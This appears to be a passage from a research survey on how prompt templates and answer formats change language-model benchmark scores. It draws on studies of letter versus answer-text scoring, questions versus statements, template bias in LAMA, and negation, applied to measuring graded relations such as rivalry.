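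| Qwen3 14B | 92.3% | 42.8% | 93.8% | 57.3% |

Without examples, the Mistral model scores 6.4 points higher than Qwen3 14B with answer text but 14.4 points lower with letters. The ranking of OPT 13B and Flan-T5 XXL reverses in a similar way. With one example, Qwen3 14B leads in both formats.

The prompt format helps explain why scores are low when the prompt has no examples. Lee and colleagues' answer-text prompts end with the question mark, without a cue such as "Answer:", so a model could reasonably continue with another question or a longer explanation. Adding one example shows that a short answer comes next, and it raised the CommonsenseQA score of the base version of Qwen3 8B from 31.1% to 70.8%.

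On HellaSwag, one example helped with the letters instead. Qwen3 14B rose from 26.9% to 87.0% with letters and stayed at about 76% with answer text, so its better format changed from answer text to letters. Lee and colleagues describe format preferences as properties of the task that left-to-right models share. Their averages support this, but the stronger models are often exceptions. Even without an example, Mistral Small 24B Instruct scored 86.3% on HellaSwag with letters and 80.7% with answer text.

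Examples don't remove every reversal. Given one example on HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.9 points ahead of the base version of Qwen3 8B with answer text but 33.5 points behind with letters. The main RelEntLess comparison used five examples with both templates, so a complete lack of examples can't explain its reversal either.

### Choosing a format for each question

If some questions suit letters and others suit answer text, a program could choose the format for each question. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, first on 200 questions per test that people had sorted by grammar. The people chose answer text when an option completed the question as a sentence, and letters when the options needed comparing. With the classifier choosing, models scored an average of 17.0 points lower on OpenBookQA and 7.9 points lower on MMLU than when each model used its better format throughout.

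The second attempt trained a classifier on labels based on the models' own results. If a model answered a training question correctly in only one format, and gave the right answer a higher probability in that format, that format became the label. If it answered correctly in both, the label was the format with the clearly larger margin between the top two answers. This classifier beat the better fixed format by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but made little difference on the other tests.

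These gains may be misleading because, according to the paper, the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer". If this is the position of the right answer, the classifier could exploit a model that always chooses the same letter by using letters when that letter is right and answer text otherwise.

The published accuracies fit this explanation closely. On PIQA, which has two options per question, Llama 3.1 8B got 51.6% with letters, about what it would get by always choosing "A". If it did, the classifier could send every question whose answer is "A" to the letter format and get them all right. The answer-text format was 81.2% accurate, so it would add about 39.3 points from the remaining 48.4% of questions, for a total of 90.9%. The paper reports 91.0%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 83.9%, and the reported figure is 83.6%.

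This doesn't prove that the right answers leaked into the classifier, but the experiment needs repeating without the index. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that individual questions have a natural format.

### Keeping the better score

OLMES uses a simpler rule, which is to run every test with both letters and answer text and keep the higher score for each model and test. This prevents some obvious mistakes. Eight of the 15 models Gu and colleagues tested got between 24.1% and 28.1% on ARC-Challenge with letters, about what guessing would give, but between 31.4% and 49.7% with answer text. The letter scores of these eight models are almost useless for measuring their knowledge of science.

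The rule assumes, like the lower-bound argument, that the higher score is more accurate. This works well when one score is at chance, but it is less convincing when both are well above chance, because the list of options may help a model in ways that have little to do with knowing the fact, such as by letting it eliminate implausible answers.

On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 85.8% with answer letters, slightly above the 83.2% of Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size. With answer text, OLMo scored 70.4% and Llama 75.8%. Perhaps OLMo's training included more multiple-choice questions like these. The rule keeps the letter scores for both models, so it ranks OLMo first.

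Keeping each model's better score can also mean comparing models across formats. On ARC-Challenge, the official scores under this rule are 50.6% for StableLM2 1.6B, from letters, and 49.7% for Falcon 7B, from answer text, a difference of 0.9 points. But StableLM2 leads by 23.4 points if both models use letters and trails by 2.4 if both use answer text. Anyone who applies the rule should therefore publish both scores, as Gu and colleagues do.

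The higher of two imprecise scores also tends to be slightly too high. For Pythia 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two formats scored 56.8% and 56.6%, and the rule selected the higher score. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points. If two formats had the same true accuracy and independent errors of this size, picking the higher score would add about 0.9 points on average. Using the same questions in both formats makes the errors less independent and the bias smaller.

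### Questions against sentences, without any options

*FIBER* (Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that these studies leave out by presenting each fact as both an unfinished sentence and a question, in English, Italian and Turkish. For the maker of macOS, the English sentence begins "macOS is product of" and the question is "Which company does macOS belong to?" Neither prompt lists options. For both formats, the researchers score the same candidate names by summing the log-probabilities of each name's tokens.

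Eight topics have one right answer per item, such as capital cities, and eight can have several, such as a country's official languages. The measure is average precision, which rewards a model for ranking the right answers near the top. If English came first among the candidates for Canada's official languages and French third, the score would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The published figures are means over many prompts. These are the English results:

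| Model | Several answers, sentence | Several answers, question | One answer, sentence | One answer, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.521 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.438 | 0.365 | 0.523 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.360 | 0.301 | 0.484 | 0.375 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.133 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.156 |

Statements did better than questions in all eight comparisons here and in 21 of 24 across the three languages. The exceptions all involved Gemma, whose scores were low in both formats. All four models are instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee better results with questions.

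One reason may be how tuned models tend to reply. A model could reasonably begin its answer to a question about Canada's official languages with "Canada has two official languages", but this lowers the probability that "English" comes first. After "The official language(s) of Canada is/are", a language is the natural next word. The Flan models in RelEntLess didn't have this problem because they were given a yes-or-no question and "Yes" was the scored word. This may be why questions helped there and not here.

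The best model sometimes changed with the format, too. On English facts with several answers, Llama 3.1 8B led Qwen2.5 7B with sentences but trailed it with questions. On Italian facts with one answer, Qwen led with sentences (0.410 to 0.386) and Llama led with questions (0.271 to 0.247). Llama led in both formats in the other four combinations of language and number of answers. The two reversals went in opposite directions, which suggests that the question format doesn't consistently favor either model.

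The comparison still doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of using a question instead of a statement, because "is product of" and "belong to" describe the relation differently, and the first is missing an article. Munis and colleagues also tested only four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

Models also seem to do worse with questions than with statements when they judge a finished claim. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compares true-or-false items worded as questions with the same items worded as statements. Final choices were less accurate with questions, except for GPT-4o on one of the two reasoning tests and a Gemma model on the other. These tasks require working out an answer, so they provide weaker evidence about stored facts than FIBER does.

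### What applies to rivals and allies

Changing the format can change which model looks best. This happened with facts, science questions and everyday situations, in models much newer than those in RelEntLess. This is the most useful result for graded relations, because it means that a comparison of models on rivalry should use more than one format, even if all the models are recent and instruction-tuned.

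Judging by FIBER's results, "Netflix is a rival of ____" is probably a better prompt than "Which company is a rival of Netflix?" if the researcher wants the probability of a name. This is most likely to hold for models similar in size and type to those FIBER tested. One of FIBER's topics, neighbouring countries, somewhat resembles rivalry because it also connects two entities of the same kind and works in both directions. Unlike rivalry, though, sharing a border is not a matter of degree.

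BoolQ is the closest test for yes-or-no questions about a pair. Llama 2 7B, a base model, got 86.1% of BoolQ questions right when Gu and colleagues compared "yes" with "no" directly, but only 57.5% when it had to choose between lettered options. A question about rivals should therefore ask for "yes" or "no" without lettered options, at least with weaker models. The result also makes it more plausible that OPT would have done better on RelEntLess if the researchers had scored "Yes" alone. However, BoolQ provides a passage that contains the answer, so it mainly tests reading.

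The large gains from letters don't carry over to a question like "Are Dell and HP competitors or rivals?", which doesn't list other pairs for the model to compare. A question that asks which of two pairs are the clearer rivals would be closer to multiple choice. Strong models might benefit from seeing both pairs, but none of these studies tested that.

High accuracy is also easier to achieve than a correct graded ranking. A multiple-choice test only compares answers to the same question, so scores don't have to be comparable across questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for Dell and HP and 0.1 for Dell and a bakery, but 0.9 for the UK and France and 0.3 for the UK and Fiji. It gives the right candidate the higher probability both times, so its accuracy is perfect. Yet it ranks the UK and France above Dell and HP, which may be the wrong order. Average precision has the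 same limitation, because FIBER calculates it separately for each prompt and treats all right answers as equally good.

The OLMES rule needs particular care here because a higher correlation may not mean that the template brings out more information about rivalry. A template can agree with people's ranking of rivals because both favour famous pairs. A researcher could use the validation sets in RelEntLess to choose a template for each model, but these sets are far smaller than Gu and colleagues' tests, which have at least 500 questions each.

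A method from recent work on facts could make the scores of statements more comparable across pairs. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses prefaces such as "The following statement is factually true:" and matching ones that end in "false". A researcher could score "Dell and HP are competitors or rivals" after each preface and subtract one log-likelihood from the other. Rare names would lower both log-likelihoods by similar amounts, so most of their effect should cancel. It is an open question whether the difference would reflect degrees of rivalry or only separate rivals from non-rivals.

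## Why can a model show a fact under one template and not under another?

A model may complete "The capital of Hungary is" correctly and still fail when the prompt for the same fact is worded differently. The retrieval explanation is that a model has to learn each way of asking as well as the fact itself, and it can learn one without the other. The added-task explanation is that some prompts involve more work than others. To answer "Are Dell and HP rivals?", a model has to make a judgement and give a verdict, while with a statement it only has to fill in the missing words. Both explanations may hold for the same model, and they often predict the same scores, so the most useful experiments distinguish between them.

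### Teaching the fact and the wording separately

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested the retrieval explanation by controlling what a small model learned about invented capitals. Their detailed analysis uses Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million parameters. They trained two copies of it in two stages:

1. Both copies learned 1,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw each pair in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and "Name the capital of A: B." The amount of text was the same for both.
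2. Both copies then trained on identical text with 1,000 new pairs, all written as statements. Each new pair came up about eleven times.

The researchers tested 300 of the new pairs with eight wordings. The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital, averaged over eight runs.

| Prompt | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
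| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The two copies learned the new capitals equally well, judging by the first row. The probability of the right answer after the statement didn't differ detectably either. But the list-style template "- Capital of X:" never got the right capital from the statement-only copy and nearly always got it from the other. (The list-completion template in RelEntLess is different because it scores a whole pair.) The second stage was identical for both copies, so the difference must come from the first stage, before either had seen the new countries. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new pairs left its list score at 0.0%.

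The five-form copy learned something fairly narrow. It had been trained on "Capital of A: B", and the list prompt adds little more than a dash to that form. It still failed most of the time on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no two consecutive tokens with any form it was trained on.

The training carried over to other facts. A copy trained on currencies instead of capitals got 90.0% of the new capitals right with the list prompt. Another copy, trained on capitals that the researchers assigned to the wrong countries, got 63.9%. This second result is not very striking, because the pairs were invented anyway and it is unclear how a model could have distinguished the wrong ones. The currency result is better evidence that a way of asking can transfer, because both the relation and the answers changed.

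When Jang and colleagues wrote only 5% of the new pairs in the five forms, the statement-only copy's list score on the remaining pairs rose from 0.0% to 38.1%, and at 20% it rose to 74.4%. Rewording 5% of the pairs as other statements raised the score to only 0.3%, so varied wording alone was not enough.

### The words just before the answer

Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made almost no difference. Across 16 wordings chosen in advance, average accuracy rose with the number of final tokens shared with the training sentence, from 2% with one token to 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four.

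The choice of noun also mattered. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both share their last two tokens with the training sentence, but the first scored 89.1% and the second 8.5%.

A researcher who gets a poor result from "Rivals of Netflix:" should try "A rival of Netflix is" before concluding anything about the model. Both are cloze prompts and neither requires a judgement, so the added-task explanation does not obviously explain any difference between their results.

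### Replacing a hidden state

Each layer of a model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. This vector combines information about the token with information from the text before it. Jang and colleagues use the term "context state" for the hidden state just before the answer.

They ran the statement-only copy on the list prompt "- Capital of X:" and, in an early layer, replaced the prompt's context state with the one from the statement "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Inserting the list prompt's state into the statement lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

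A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a prompt about a currency (94.6%). The inserted state must therefore have made the model use information about X that was already available elsewhere, rather than supplying the answer itself.

Part of the effect came from the word "is" alone. A state from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, restored 73.4% in the same layer. Two layers later, it restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about other countries still restored at least 70%. By that layer, the useful part of the state apparently depended on the prompt being about a particular country.

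The researchers could also affect later retrieval by intervening during training. While the model trained on the usual statements, they shifted its context state towards the state that another wording would have produced. When they then tested the model without intervening again, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after training with a random shift and 2.4% after training with no shift. The training sentences were the same in all three cases.

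### From invented capitals to ordinary models

These experiments show that a model can contain a fact and still fail completely on a reasonable prompt for it. They don't show how often this happens with facts that models learn in their original training. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on invented facts stated in a single wording. A model's original training text mentions Dell and HP in news reports, product comparisons and forum questions, so a gap as large as 0% against 98% is much less likely.

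Without any practice in other forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3% with the list prompt, while the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B got 4.0%. A model's earlier training data seems to matter more here than its size.

The order of training also differs. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) describes the usual order, in which a model first trains on books and articles that contain facts, and later on questions and answers, so that questions can bring out the facts it has stored. Flan-T5 was trained in this order. Jang and colleagues taught the forms before the facts or along with them. They did not test whether later instruction tuning can have the same effect, but their results make it plausible.

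Facts that models learned in ordinary training provide some evidence for the retrieval explanation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares the internal components that models use for short and long answers. On all six measures, the components were more similar for facts that a model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one. This is only a correlation, because learning a fact poorly might cause both the error and the difference in components.

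### Questions about language

Hu and Levy (2023) gave an early and influential statement of the added-task explanation in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They argue that to answer a question about a sentence in the prompt, a model needs both the relevant knowledge of language and the ability to apply it to that sentence and report the result. Measuring the sentence's probability directly requires only the knowledge.

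They tested this in four experiments:

| Task | Direct measure | Question-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Probability of "wings" after a question asking for the next word |
| Compare two words | "Arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same two words, after a question that offers both |
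| Judge one sentence | Probability of "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Yes" or "No" to whether one of them is good English |
| Compare two sentences | The same two probabilities | "1" or "2" to which sentence is better |

Each task had three question-based prompts. The six models were Flan-T5 in three sizes, an early GPT-3 model, and two later versions with further training. The study scored all the question prompts using probabilities rather than written answers, so the effect of asking a question is not mixed with the effect of reading written answers.

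The direct measure did best in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when the prompt gave it an instruction. Hu and Levy also checked whether the two kinds of measure preferred the same answers by the same margins. The correlation between the margins generally fell as the task moved away from predicting a word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

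The single-sentence test put the questions at a disadvantage compared with the direct measure. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.7 for the bad one. It answers "Yes" to both, so its accuracy is 50%, even though it ranks the sentences correctly, which is all the direct measure requires. Ranking competing answers by the probability of "Yes" also depends only on their order, so a general preference for "Yes" would affect those results less.

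### Is a model's behaviour its competence?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who knows the grammar may still lose track of a long sentence and get the verb wrong, then correct it when given more time.

Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's failures can't be excused by tiredness or lack of time. As Hu and Levy read him, a model's weights and the text before a word fix the probabilities of that word. Extra time would not change the result, so a failure must reflect a flaw in the model's competence.

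Hu and Levy reply that competence can instead mean the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance its responses to prompts. A model may then assign the right probability to a sentence but be unable to use it when asked about the sentence. They add that a model's errors can be corrected by putting examples in the prompt or having the model write out its reasoning first, which would be strange if the knowledge were missing.

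A failure on one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, even though Katzir is right that the weights and the prompt determine the output. On the list prompt for invented capitals, for example, changing one hidden state turned nearly every failure into a success while the weights and the prompt stayed the same.

The same experiment makes it hard to equate competence with sentence probabilities, at least for facts. The statement-only copy almost never completed "X's capital is" correctly, although that is an ordinary way to begin a sentence. Judged by its probabilities after that wording, it would have seemed to know hardly any of the capitals. Measuring probabilities directly avoids the demands of a question, but the result still depends on the wording.

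### The same comparison with knowledge of the world

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested which events are likely, which is closer to rivalry and influence than grammar is. Some of their sentence pairs differ only in who does what to whom, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Direction matters in much the same way in "Socrates influenced Plato".

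They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. These are Mistral's results on pairs of this kind:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two sentences | 82% | 73% |
| Question: which sentence is more plausible, 1 or 2? | 63% | 84% |
| Rating of each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Question about each sentence: plausible, yes or no? | 14% | 46% |

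Guessing would give 50% on the other measures and 25% on the last one, where the model has to answer correctly for both sentences. People scored 95%.

Instruction tuning improved the answers to the choice question by 21 points and made the sentence probabilities less accurate. Tuning T5 XL into Flan-T5 XL had a similar effect. But the tuned versions of Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with every prompt, even though their sentence probabilities were right 74% and 71% of the time on the same pairs. Instruction tuning alone was therefore not enough, and the content of the tuning, or what the base model could already do, must have made a difference. Mistral's base version was already above chance on the choice question.

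Sentence probabilities also reflected the effect of context less reliably than key-word probabilities, which is another reason to score only the words that matter. In a second experiment, a preceding sentence made a strange event acceptable, for instance by explaining that a girl with a beak had dressed up as a canary. The key word, here "beak", was more probable after such an explanation than after an irrelevant sentence in 90% to 99% of cases, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models adjust after an unexpected word, which makes the rest of the sentence less surprising.

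### What changes in larger models

If questions are hard because they add a task, better models should have less trouble with them. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this idea from psychology, where young children can fail a test because they don't follow the instructions. The paper compares direct and question-based scores in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

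The gap between the two scores generally shrank as models got larger, both for predicting words and for judging grammar. It also shrank as OLMo 7B was trained. None of these models had instruction tuning, so tuning cannot be the only thing that enables models to answer questions. For grammar, however, the gap stayed about the same across the sizes of Pythia and OLMo, and these models did little better than chance when asked directly.

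*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) extended the range of model sizes to 405 billion parameters. Across 21 models, sentence probabilities gave better results on grammar than questions did below 70 billion parameters, and worse results from 70 billion up. Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

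The study also tested whether a model's answers depend on its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, even among the largest models. This counts against the simplest version of the added-task explanation, in which a question makes the model report what a direct measurement would have shown. The answers seem to draw on partly different information. The result doesn't rule out a small advantage that the study failed to detect, but the comparison with near twins makes the test a careful one.

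The added-task explanation also can't account for questions doing better than probabilities, because removing the added task should only make the two equal. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, proposes that probabilities are also at a disadvantage when the text is something a model would rarely write. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models on emphasis. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Sentence probabilities were above chance for every model and did better than questions in the small models. But the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences.

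Pasternak then replaced the capitals and other usual marks of emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but more with sentence probabilities. Choice questions did significantly better in twelve cases, up from five.

Unusual names, such as Wickes and Screwfix, could put sentence probabilities at the same disadvantage in a test of rivalry.

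Yes-or-no questions gave worse results than choices, though, and with the random symbols the results were close to chance. A general preference for "Yes" can't be the reason, because Pasternak in effect compared the log-odds of "Yes" for the two sentences. A ranking of rivals depends on the same kind of comparison. Yes-or-no questions worked well for Flan-T5 XXL on rivalry, but Pasternak's results suggest that a choice between two pairs may work better in a large model. The researcher would have to ask in both orders because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out, if a model chooses by position, its score measures the strength of that preference.

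Questions can also do better when researchers want to measure a conclusion that a reader draws, because they can ask for that conclusion explicitly. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". Questions were more accurate than direct probabilities in nearly all models, and the exceptions were small Flan-T5 models. Judging how clearly two companies are rivals is arguably closer to drawing such an inference than to judging grammar.

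### Predictions for base, tuned and larger models

The two explanations can be turned into predictions about what should happen when a researcher changes the model or the prompt:

| Change | Retrieval explanation | Added-task explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Helps with wordings that resemble the tuning prompts, even for facts the tuning did not cover | Helps with questions in general and leaves statement scores about the same |
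| A larger model, same training text | No clear reason for a smaller gap | Smaller gap between questions and statements |
| A new ending for the same statement | Can change the result greatly | Little change, because the task is the same |
| Higher accuracy on questions | Answers may still disagree with statement scores | Answers should agree more with statement scores |

The results for invented capitals confirm the retrieval explanation's prediction about endings. The evidence on size supports the added-task explanation. Hu and Frank found that the gap shrank as model size increased in the Llama 2 family. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models had no more opportunity to see questions. A larger model may still learn more forms from the same text, so this result does not rule out the retrieval explanation. The low agreement in accurate models counts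 against the idea that questions and statements measure the same thing and differ only in difficulty.

The results for instruction tuning are mixed. Mistral and the Flan models fit both explanations, while Falcon and MPT fit neither without some assumption about their tuning. OPT-IML is hard to use as evidence because its score included the whole prompt. Bondielli and colleagues found that tuning barely changed statement scores. The added-task explanation predicts this result, but the retrieval explanation is also consistent with it if the tuning text contained few plain statements.

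Tuning can also change whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Further training after the base stage made Qwen3 models give the remembered answer less often, by 12.7 points on average. It made Ministral-3 Instruct models give it more often, by 20.9 points. Wording had a larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points, although the paper's abstract puts the maximum at 80. Templates with example pairs also add information to the prompt, so some of the difference between templates may come from how much weight the model gives that information relative to what it has stored.

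Looking for the parts of a model that make judgements is a more direct way to test the added-task explanation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies components that several judging tasks share. Gemma-3-12B relied on them far more than Qwen2.5-7B did when checking a claim. Disabling them also made the Gemma-3 models worse at completing factual statements, by more than a control could explain, which did not happen in the other model families. Judging and recalling therefore seem fairly separate in some models and intertwined in others, so turning a statement into a question may reduce accuracy more in some models than in others.

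None of these studies used graded relations. To separate the explanations for rivalry, a researcher could train a base model on yes-or-no questions about alliances, then ask it about rivals using one question that ends like the training questions and one that ends differently. Both would be scored by the probability of "Yes". If the score improved only with the familiar ending, that would favour the retrieval explanation. If both scores improved equally, the model would more likely have learned something general about judging pairs.

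## How much of a score comes from the template and not from the entities?

Template bias is a template's tendency to favour certain answers whatever entities the researcher inserts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, found an extreme case in LAMA's template for religion. When they replaced the subject with a meaningless token, BERT-base still gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% among the candidate religions. It also answered "Christian" when the subject was "Albanians", for whom LAMA's answer is "Muslim". A correct answer of "Christian" for someone else is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that person.

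### Hiding the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, applied this test to BERT-large and all 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA. They used LAMA's handwritten templates, the ones Jiang and colleagues mined from Wikipedia, and AutoPrompt's strings of trigger tokens. For each template, they did the following:

1. They inserted the real subjects, as in "Steve Jobs was born in ____", and recorded how the model's predictions were distributed over the possible answers.
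2. They hid the subject too, leaving "____ was born in ____", and recorded the probability of each answer in the second blank.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two distributions.

With all three kinds of template, the correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. The birthplaces that BERT predicted most often for real people were largely the ones it was most likely to predict when the prompt didn't name a person.

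For a minority of relations the correlation was low. Cao and colleagues attribute most of these exceptions to the subject's type. For example, "____ is a ____" could end in almost anything, but putting a river's name in the first blank rules out most of the possibilities. Even in these relations, the model may be using only the subject's type.

The main tests with real subjects use a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, built for them with the same relations as LAMA and a similar size. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often.

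| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Items covered by the model's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers are spread much more evenly in WIKI-UNI than in LAMA, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. For more than half of the relations, the distributions of its predictions on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8. Accuracy fell by almost half on WIKI-UNI, apparently because LAMA's common answers happen to be ones that BERT tends to predict anyway.

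Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT is mostly guessing, with moderate guidance from the subject, but their correlations compare totals and can't show how many individual answers were guesses. Xu and colleagues report that always giving the template's top answer would get only 1.05% of WIKI-UNI right with the handwritten templates, while BERT-base got 20.0% right when it had the subjects. So the subjects must contribute a good deal, even if the template determines which wrong answers are most common.

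The two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. Safavi and Koutra observed in 2021 that researchers in this field each set their own standard for what a model should know, so the disagreement is not surprising.

### How many points is the template worth?

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They ran each prompt once with the real subject and once with a meaningless one, subtracted the second final vector from the first, and let the model predict the answer from the difference. These are BERT-base's results:

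| Template | LAMA, favourite answer only | LAMA, normal | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI, normal | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

On LAMA, the correction reduces OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates from 12.6 points to 1.7. Llama 2 7B shows the same pattern with handwritten templates. Its score falls from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA and rises from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI, so the bias is not limited to BERT.

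A model can give the answer a template favours because it knows the fact, so we can't conclude that 5.2 of the 37.1 points come from the template. Xu and colleagues argue that the correction removes lucky guesses, because for the optimised prompts, up to about 90% of the correct answers it turned wrong were ones the template favoured. But a correction that was too strong would turn the same answers wrong. They also found that the correction raised accuracy on LAMA after they dropped the items whose correct answer the template favoured, but almost any method that penalises favoured answers would raise accuracy on the remaining items. The improvement on WIKI-UNI is better evidence because no answer in that dataset is much more common than the others.

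Optimised prompts can also draw correct answers from a model that contains no facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed this with a network that had BERT's architecture but random weights. OptiPrompt found prompts that made the network answer some of LAMA's questions correctly, mostly by always producing the most common answer. Zhong et al. also tested a simple classifier that learned only which answers go with which words in the subjects' names. It got 24.6% of LAMA right without any language model, partly because some names contain the answer, as with the BMW M Coupe, which is made by BMW.

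Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that such controls could predict from those they could not. AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the handwritten templates on the predictable facts, but only 2.4 points higher on the others. OptiPrompt's gains were 34.1 and 8.7 points, so it probably brings out some additional knowledge. AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every item in LAMA. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, and also found that tuned prompts bias models toward particular answers more than handwritten ones do.

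The template can affect the score even when its wording is natural. BERT-large predicted where people worked much more accurately with "x was born in y" (40.3%) than with "x used to work in y" (11.0%). Cao and colleagues point out that the first template biases the model towards answers much closer to LAMA's. Some people work where they were born, which may also have helped.

### What examples add

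Putting ten example facts in the prompt raised BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%. Cao and colleagues then ranked the correct answer among candidates of the same type, such as cities. Its rank improved for 33.1% of the queries, worsened for 31.5% and stayed the same for the rest. The examples had helped the model predict the right type of answer, but not the right answer within that type.

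The same could happen with a list of rivals. Five example pairs might make a model assign higher probability to pairs of companies or football clubs without making it better at distinguishing rivals from other pairs of the same kind. Newer models learn much more from examples than BERT did, so researchers would have to measure the size of this effect again.

### Does the model respond to the relation at all?

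If a model ignores the words that express a relation, changing them should make little difference to its answers. "Not" is a convenient test because it reverses a statement's meaning while leaving the names and nearly all the other words in place. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added it to LAMA's statements and tested BERT and several older models. The rankings of possible answers with and without "not" usually had a Spearman correlation above 0.85. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly", and the log-probability of "fly" rose from −0.5 in the first to −0.3 in the second.

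Kassner and Schütze checked whether a shared template alone could explain a high correlation between rankings with and without "not". They changed the subject instead, for instance from Einstein to Newton. With two exceptions, this changed the rankings significantly more than adding "not" did. The rankings therefore depended much more on the names than on "not".

A second experiment added a misleading word before statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", the model answered "talk". For the largest group of Wikidata relations, about 60% of the correct completions became wrong when the misleading word was one of the model's own less likely answers, compared with 22% when the word was chosen at random. With 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" in between, the model's own less likely answers still made 41% of the completions wrong. This is a concern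 for few-shot templates, because the example pairs put other names before the pair being tested.

Newer models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered correctly without the negation, it repeated that answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

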